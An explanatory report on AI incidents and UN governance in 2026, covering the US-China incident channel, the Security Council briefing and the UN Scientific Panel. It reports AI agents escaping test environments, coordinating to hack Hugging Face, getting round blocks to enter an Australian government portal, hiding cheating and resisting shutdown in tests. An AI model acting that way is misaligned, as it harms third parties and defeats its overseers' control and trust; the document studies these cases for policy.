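# AI incidents at the United Nations and the US-China communication channel

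## What happened in September 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). The agreement came at the end of a week in which world leaders gathered at the United Nations (UN) in New York and the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

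On Sunday 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Despite its title, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes this as an American proposal, and adds that Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI". Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (*AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, The Straits Times).

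The Security Council met on Wednesday 23 September, with the French foreign minister in the chair. The speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build the most capable AI models, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Xi's state visit to Washington also began on 23 September. The White House announced the US-China communication channel late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version, *China and the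 United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. It covers the channel in one sentence of its seventh point, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo.

On Tuesday and Wednesday, Trump and Kratsios told the UN that the United States would not accept global governance of AI. In his Tuesday speech, Trump also repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Yet by Friday the United States had accepted a warning line on the dangers of AI with China, its main rival in the technology. The summit did not change Trump's mind about cooperation in general. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on Saturday, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's acceptance is easier to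 understand, since its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had called in the Council for a global governance framework based on consensus.

### The terms

Since September 2026 the US government has written "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. Trump's reason is that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), while the Chinese ministry described the same channel as one for "AI incidents". The White House says the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the ministry's English text keeps the old one. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean an AI far beyond human ability, but an "SI incident" in the American sense need not involve one.

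*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that only plays chess or reads number plates, a single frontier model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable two years later, so a government that writes "frontier AI" into an agreement has to say how it will keep the category up to date.

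An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). A simple chatbot gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent starts with a goal, takes a first step with one of its tools, checks the result and chooses the next step. It may repeat this hundreds of times without anyone approving each step. Its mistakes are therefore actions, and some of them happen on other people's computers.

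In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke out of the closed environments where the company was testing them, coordinated with one another through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation takes this account from the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Both conditions must hold. If a criminal directs an agent to break into a bank, that is misuse, because the agent is doing what its operator wants. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files and an engineer switches it off within seconds, that is a malfunction. The term still covers a very wide range, from agents that run uncontrolled for an afternoon to AI systems that improve themselves and permanently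 escape human control. The Council's meeting was concerned with the second possibility. Speakers often use the term for both, so it helps to ask which one they mean.

An *AI incident* is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously, but no definition is generally accepted. Some definitions cover only harm. Others include dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. A government can also set a threshold of seriousness, as Bessent did when he spoke of incidents that could affect national security.

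China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not define "incident" when it announced the channel, and neither did the White House in the sentences that The Korea Times quotes. Definitions vary in what they cover. If an agent escaped from its test environment, entered a power company's network, changed nothing, and was back under its developers' control within the hour, that would clearly be an incident under a definition that includes dangerous behaviour, but not under one that requires harm. Under a national security threshold, the answer would depend on who was judging. A medical chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose would be an incident under almost any general definition, but hardly a matter for a line between Washington and Beijing.

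The remaining terms come from diplomacy. A *direct line*, commonly called a hotline, is a standing, tested communication link between two governments or militaries. "Standing" means that the equipment, the staff and the procedure for answering are in place before anyone needs them. The best-known example has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963 and carries written messages, not phone calls. Having a direct line does not by itself oblige either side to use it.

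A *notification* is a message in which one state tells another about an event before being asked, under an agreed duty or practice. The *trigger* is the agreed condition under which a state must or may send that message. Notification differs from public disclosure. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, on the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. This was public disclosure by the affected government. A notification would be a message to Canberra from another government, probably the American one, since OpenAI is an American company.

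Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism", but in the September agreement, announced five days later, the two governments called it a "communication channel". The second term is broader because a channel could include a duty to report, but it could also be a line that the governments use without owing each other any reports.

A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as sharing information or contacts, that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Direct lines and notifications are both examples. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead, so that a general who saw columns moving near the border would already know they were on exercise. The commitment was voluntary and did not require any state to give up weapons.

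Finally, *global governance of AI* means rules, standards or institutions for AI set above the level of single states. An international agency that inspected AI laboratories would be a clear example. Talks about AI at the UN don't meet this definition, which is why Kratsios used the word "drift" to object to where they might lead. A communication channel between two governments doesn't meet it either, because it places nothing above them.

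### The two UN bodies

Trump spoke in one UN body and Kratsios in another, and the two have very different powers.

The General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states, each with one vote. Every September, heads of state and government come to New York for its "general debate", where they give prepared speeches with little actual debate and no vote afterward. The speeches show what governments care about. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in 2026, while only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier.

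At other times the Assembly votes on resolutions. It can decide matters inside the UN, such as the budget or the creation of a new body, and it used that power in 2025 to create the Scientific Panel. Its resolutions on what states should do are recommendations. A government can vote for one and then ignore it without breaking any law, although its reputation may suffer. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it.

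The Security Council has 15 members and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. To pass a resolution on a matter of substance, the Council needs at least nine votes in favour. Any permanent member can veto the resolution by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, every member state must carry out the Council's decisions, including states that were not on the Council when it made them. The Council can enforce its decisions with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

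The Security Council has occasionally used this power to make general rules. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups. No parliament had to ratify the resolution first. A Council resolution on AI could in principle work the same way, but China and the United States can each veto it.

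However, the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, including what the Council discusses. The presidency rotates among the members each month, and the president has considerable freedom to propose meetings. France held the presidency in September 2026 and used it to call the meeting on frontier AI. The meeting was a briefing, in which invited speakers address the members, the members respond with statements, and nobody votes on a rule.

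A debate in either body therefore produces speeches and a written record. It may persuade governments or prepare the ground for a resolution, but it does not oblige any state to act. Kratsios had no text to veto on 23 September, and Fu Cong's call for a global framework did not commit China or any other state to one. The channel that followed two days later rests on an agreement between two governments and needed no UN vote.

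## How did AI come before the United Nations, and what has the UN set up?

By the time France put frontier AI before the Security Council in September 2026, other parts of the UN had been discussing AI for 13 years. Diplomats in Geneva debated weapons that choose their own targets, while the General Assembly and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, dealt with civilian uses of AI. Renata Dwan helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology and now works at the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. She told Mark Leon Goldberg's podcast *Global Dispatches* that the Security Council "has followed rather than led" these discussions.

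AI incidents fit poorly into the division between civilian and military tracks, because a single incident can involve both. For example, a company's agent could escape from a test and end up in a defence ministry's network.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The military track began in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, warned that machines might soon attack people without a human deciding to do so. He asked governments to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules for them.

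An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A person activates it, and it then strikes whatever its sensors match to a stored description. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

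Governments took up Heyns's concern under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members regulate each kind of weapon by adding a protocol, as they have for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

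The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a new protocol or the negotiations that might lead to one. Much of the diplomacy has therefore been about the wording of mandates. In 2023 the members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that the United Nations (2025) repeats in its report on a later meeting. Governments that opposed a treaty could accept this because the elements might end up in a political declaration with no legal force. The approach had some success. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

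The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with those elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had set out campaigners' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block it.

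Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both views have merit. The group may now draft a whole instrument, which it could not do before. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and governments have put off until 2028 the question of whether the instrument should be binding.

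The General Assembly decides by vote, so it can get around the consensus rule. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in its disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument. The supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the Convention, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the main military powers stayed out.

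In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole, which can include weapons as well as software for analysing intelligence or planning operations. Guterres followed with a report recommending that states open a dedicated process on the subject.

### From ethics to the Global Digital Compact

The civilian track has more branches. The Human Rights Council began passing resolutions on AI in 2019, amid concern about privacy, surveillance and bias. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Dwan says it has the widest support among governments of the hundreds of sets of AI principles that now exist. Governments are meant to apply its principles in their own laws, but no court can make them do so.

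In 2023 Guterres tried to pull these strands together by appointing the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. The group considered proposing an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. Although the group could only advise, governments took up the panel and the dialogue within a year. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the Scientific Panel as a direct product of the group's recommendation.

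In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI. The US resolution, adopted on 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, called for international cooperation to build AI capacity in developing countries. Each government let the other's resolution pass without a vote.

On 22 September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not a treaty. Its main commitments on AI were to create an independent scientific panel and to start a global dialogue on governance.

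### Why many developing countries distrusted "safety"

AI safety met resistance while governments were negotiating the Compact. Dwan recalls developing countries asking, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They also suspected that the rich countries wanted an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under that 1968 treaty, five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members renounced such weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries came to see this as a bad bargain. The five still have their weapons, and exporting countries restrict sales of equipment that could also be used to make weapons.

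An AI version could come about if the governments with the leading companies declared the most capable models dangerous and agreed to limit who may build them, use them or buy the chips to run them. Countries that already have the technology would lose little, while other countries would have to ask them for something that might have helped their hospitals, farms and schools. Those countries could be excluded even if the danger were real and nobody acted in bad faith.

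Unequal access to computing power and to governance discussions explains why the suspicion was so widespread. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. The report also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

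Yet the same report contains a good argument for developing countries to care about safety. They are more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means of limiting the damage. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so safeguards that work in English can fail elsewhere. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, adds that countries which adopt AI without basic cyber defences may import vulnerabilities faster than capabilities. A government with nobody able to test a model cannot protect its citizens from that model's faults. Much of the "capacity" that developing countries ask for is therefore also necessary for safety. Dwan now sees growing agreement that the UN should discuss safety and risk management.

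### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly carried out the Compact's two promises on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. The resolution sets the rules for both new bodies and excludes AI for military purposes from their work.

The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, none may work for the UN, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, with the United States voting against. They come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

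Every year the Panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. It may tell governments, for example, that no reliable method exists for keeping a certain kind of agent under control, but not that they should license or ban such agents. The UN's climate panel follows a similar rule, but governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, while the AI panel decides for itself what goes into its reports.

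The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. The report covers topics from jobs to child safety, and several of its findings relate directly to AI incidents. The Panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and evidence that some already do. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

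The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that make rules early have little evidence to guide them, but if they wait for more, they may act too late for the rules to help. The report is itself an example, since Ressa said at the launch that its figures ran only through May and already felt old. She also called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on the text. This broad agreement gives its warnings about control more weight than they would have in a document by a few like-minded researchers.

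An Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why they had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its scientific work. Ressa said the Panel had deliberately left out policy advice so that the report would be usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript.

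### The first Global Dialogue

Five days later, the Panel's findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent months consulting governments and others. Attendance figures vary. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records the co-chairs telling the press that there were more than 4,000 participants and about 170 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200. The co-chairs' official summary in September gave lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. Even on the lower count, five in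 six UN member states took part.

The co-chairs also received more than 1,500 written submissions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, summarised them in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many of the people who put safety first therefore probably live in countries whose governments put capacity first, which suggests that the split is not simply between poor countries that want access and rich ones that want safety. A government that fears falling behind has reason to ask for computers and training, while organisations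 that work with the public see more of the harm. The submissions came from people who chose to write in, so they show what the participants wanted and cannot be treated as a measure of public opinion.

The speeches in Geneva, at the UN's only universal meeting on AI, also showed a division over human rights. Three legal scholars who compared them in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The one theme that recurred across these groups and could lead to commitments was access to the technology. The scholars found very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The Security Council took up that subject 11 weeks later.

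The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They found convergence on broad points, including the need to invest in poorer countries' capacity and to protect children, and wrote that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task because the Assembly has told them to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Joris de Mooij writes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also pulls any agreement towards the lowest common denominator.

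### The Security Council's first three meetings

Before 2026 the Security Council held three high-level meetings on AI. In each case the country holding the presidency called the meeting.

The United Kingdom called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. He warned that AI could disrupt strategic stability, the balance that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another. Secretary-General António Guterres was concerned about malfunctioning AI systems and the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, and he welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the dangers came from misuse and unpredictability, and that no standards existed for testing AI systems for either. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative,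 Artificial Intelligence* also records a proposal by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a Council working group on AI.

The United States called the second meeting, in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Blinken said that if algorithms in weapons systems malfunction, "they could accidentally spark a conflict". A direct line is meant to contain this kind of accident. Guterres told the Council that an AI arms race creates the conditions for "misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes". The US government at the time wanted "rules of the road for AI" and praised the Global Digital Compact.

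Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the invited experts, was far less worried. He said there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI, which could not really reason or plan. According to the United Nations transcript, he expected even superintelligent systems to "do our bidding and remain under our control". Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated an attack on another company. That episode is evidence against LeCun's view of how little AI could plan, but it does not settle what superintelligent systems would do.

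South Korea called the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, and President Lee Jae-myung chaired it. Guterres asked for human control over every use of force and for more transparency and confidence-building between states. Bengio warned that if capabilities kept growing without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He added that rival countries may not trust each other, so any agreement between them would need technical means of checking that each side keeps its promises, like those developed for nuclear weapons. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

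None of the three meetings produced binding rules. The closest follow-up was a joint statement on 31 December 2025, in which Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece said the Council should keep monitoring AI's effects on peace and security but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

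### What the UN could do about an incident

Suppose an AI agent built in one country entered a power company's network in another, and the second country's government did not know whether this was an accident or an attack. Several UN bodies could discuss the event, but their powers differ.

The Scientific Panel could write a thematic brief on the case, and its co-chairs could discuss it with the General Assembly at one of their updates, which the rules allow up to twice a year. But the Panel's job is to assess existing research. The Assembly gave it no power to inspect a company or demand its records, and it could not advise either government what to do. If the agent belonged to an army, the case would fall outside the Panel's mandate.

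The Global Dialogue could put the incident on its agenda at its next annual meeting, which lasts two days at most. It can bring governments and companies together and might eventually help them agree on what counts as an incident, but it cannot adopt rules. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel is guaranteed to continue, since the Assembly may reconsider both when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

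The weapons talks would not cover an AI agent that enters a computer network it was not meant to enter, because such an agent is not a weapon that selects and attacks targets. A finished protocol would restrict only what states may use in war, and would bind only the states that joined it. The General Assembly could only recommend a common procedure for reporting such events.

Only the Security Council could meet within hours and order states to act. But if the agent came from the United States or China, that country could veto the order. The Council would also depend on the two governments for facts, and they might already have misread each other by the time it met.

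*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July 2026 that truly binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Some of his colleagues put more hope in technical standards, which companies often follow because customers and regulators expect them to. The ITU already has a standard for benchmarking large AI models, and a shared test or reporting format would help governments compare what they know. But standards do not provide warnings of incidents in progress, and neither the Panel's mandate nor the Dialogue's obliges any state to send them.

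## What did the Security Council hear in September 2026, and why did incidents become common ground?

By the time the Security Council met on 23 September 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers several times that year, mostly while their developers were testing them. Two of these cases shaped the meeting. In July, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, was one of the Council's four invited speakers. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on the day of the meeting.

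### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. Hugging Face later reconstructed it and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Nearly 700 agents took part, according to Newsit's *Σάλος στην Αυστραλία* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents also compromised parts of its own infrastructure.

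OpenAI publicly admitted within weeks of the attack that the agents were its own, though sources disagree slightly about the date. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives July, the month of the attack, while Mediafax's *Premierul Australiei acuză un agent de inteligență artificială al OpenAI* gives August.

OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a public library of ready-made code for programmers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests, and Meta has said that its models hacked other organisations. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies that built the agents.

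### The Australian case

Newspaper accounts of the Australian case differ, so this one follows Albanese's own, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI were using an internal model to look up information online about public spending on medicine. The agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them. In Albanese's words, it "didn't accept no for an answer". It gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, opened both public and non-public files, and wrote files to the internal server. Albanese said investigators had so far found no sign that the agent had reached personal information or the wider network of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

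The news took more than three months to reach the public:

| Date in 2026 | Who learnt of it, and how |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers the activity while reviewing its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the government's cyber security centre |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
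| 19–20 September | Albanese and his office learn of it |
| 23 September | Albanese speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tells the press |

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its email to a public mailbox was unacceptable. The complaint is fair, but it covers only part of the delay. OpenAI took 84 days to write to the Australian government. For much of that time it did not know what its agent had done, but it waited at least ten days after finding out. The Australian government then took another nine or ten days to get the warning from the mailbox to the prime minister.

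OpenAI described the case in milder words than Albanese did. The Tribune's *OpenAI agent hacked into government website, says Australian PM* quotes a spokesman who said that the models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". He said the activity involved several government websites and services, while Albanese described access to one portal. Newsit reports that Albanese also warned that three more health-related sites might be affected. In both accounts, an OpenAI model gained access without permission.

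At the press conference, a journalist asked whether the AI had done this by itself or a state was behind it. Australian officials could answer because OpenAI had told them. If they had found the agent's files on the server in July without being told about them, they would have had good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service. By Albanese's account, the company's email was the first warning Australia received, so no other government had warned it earlier. He declined to say whether he had raised the matter with Trump when they met the evening before, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

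### Why France took the subject to the Security Council

The Security Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to explain why a software problem belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes "dual-use" expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument concerns people who misuse AI and resembles the reasoning behind resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction.

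Other supporters of the meeting worried more about AI systems that nobody is directing. A European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control. The diplomat said the key question was whether we could one day see "algorithms interacting with each other trigger a war", and that these issues "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council that the dangers were serious enough to concern it and not only ministries of economy or communications, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

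The summer's cases are weak evidence for a danger of war. No one is known to have been hurt, and Australia and the United States are allies. The argument is that the same kind of intrusion between rivals could endanger peace, even if the agent did little damage, if one of them mistook a failed test for the start of an attack. This is a reasonable basis for a Council discussion, although it supports better communication more directly than it supports regulation.

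### What the speakers proposed

Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, spoke first. He told ambassadors that over the summer AI agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other computer systems and changed answers to hide their cheating. He called these "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", according to Stanciuc. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. His proposed remedies included a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

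Two governments cannot compare their reports without a common definition of an incident. Officials could disagree even about whether the Medicare case counts as one, since no personal data seems to have leaked.

Altman asked for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could tell one another about new vulnerabilities and threats. Classification would help an official decide within minutes whether to alert a minister, and a secure channel would ensure that warnings reached somebody who could act on them. OpenAI had neither when it wrote to a public mailbox in Australia less than two weeks earlier.

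Amodei proposed a notification system for AI incidents that are significant to global security. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) describes it as international reporting of serious safety incidents. His threshold is high, similar to the national security one that Bessent had mentioned three days earlier. A high threshold limits the number of messages so that officials take each one seriously, but it would also leave out many cases, perhaps including the Medicare portal. Amodei also made two larger requests, for narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to test models and verify that states keep their promises.

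Delangue spoke as the victim of an incident, but he stressed that his company, Hugging Face, had also used AI to defend itself, The Indian Express reports. It had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker can also hinder a defender, who has to study the same malicious code.

Delangue's proposal was more technically detailed than the others. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outside experts could use a trace to check a developer's account of an incident and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. But a full trace could also show other attackers what worked, and it might reveal details of the model that a company wants to keep from competitors. He also complained that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human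 were frightening the public, and said such stories should not drive decisions.

All four speakers asked for better reporting of incidents, though they disagreed about much else. Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI and said that companies were choosing to race and could stop. Delangue wanted more open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

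Governments disagreed about how far to go beyond reporting. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom at the dawn of the nuclear age and called for international regulation (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The US representative opposed new global structures, while China's ambassador listed emergency response among the subjects for cooperation.

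### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Two days before the meeting, 22 leaders included incident reporting in a joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September. The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Albanese's name was on the text two days before he told the public about the Medicare portal.

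The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations for common standards and more transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

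The call's wording on incidents does not specify which incidents are serious, how soon a report is due, who should receive it or whether companies must supply the facts. The call is also non-binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Without the United States and China, the signatories could exchange reports about incidents that affected them but could not count on hearing from the governments that host the leading developers.

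Stubb and Støre wrote the call so that others could join later. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), they decided not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. Stubb would personally like an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hopes to bring in Washington and Beijing.

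Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, considers this approach too timid. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments have lost control of companies, not of a technology. A global agreement would take years, he says, while Europe and the United States could enforce their existing laws against hacking now. His point about speed is fair, and the Medicare case may test those laws. But a national prosecutor can act only after learning of an incident, and the evidence may be in another country.

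### Why incidents are easier to agree on than limits

Governments can ask for reports of AI incidents without taking a side on whether AI threatens humanity, because an incident has already happened and leaves logs and a date. Albanese and OpenAI described the 18 June incident differently, but neither disputed that it happened. To agree that nobody should train a model above a certain capability, governments would need a shared forecast of how dangerous such a model would be, and they don't have one. Trump calls the safety warnings a hoax, while Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

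Governments can still argue about whether an event was serious, or even whether it was an accident, but both sides can examine the evidence about that event. Evidence about a model that nobody has built yet is much harder to find.

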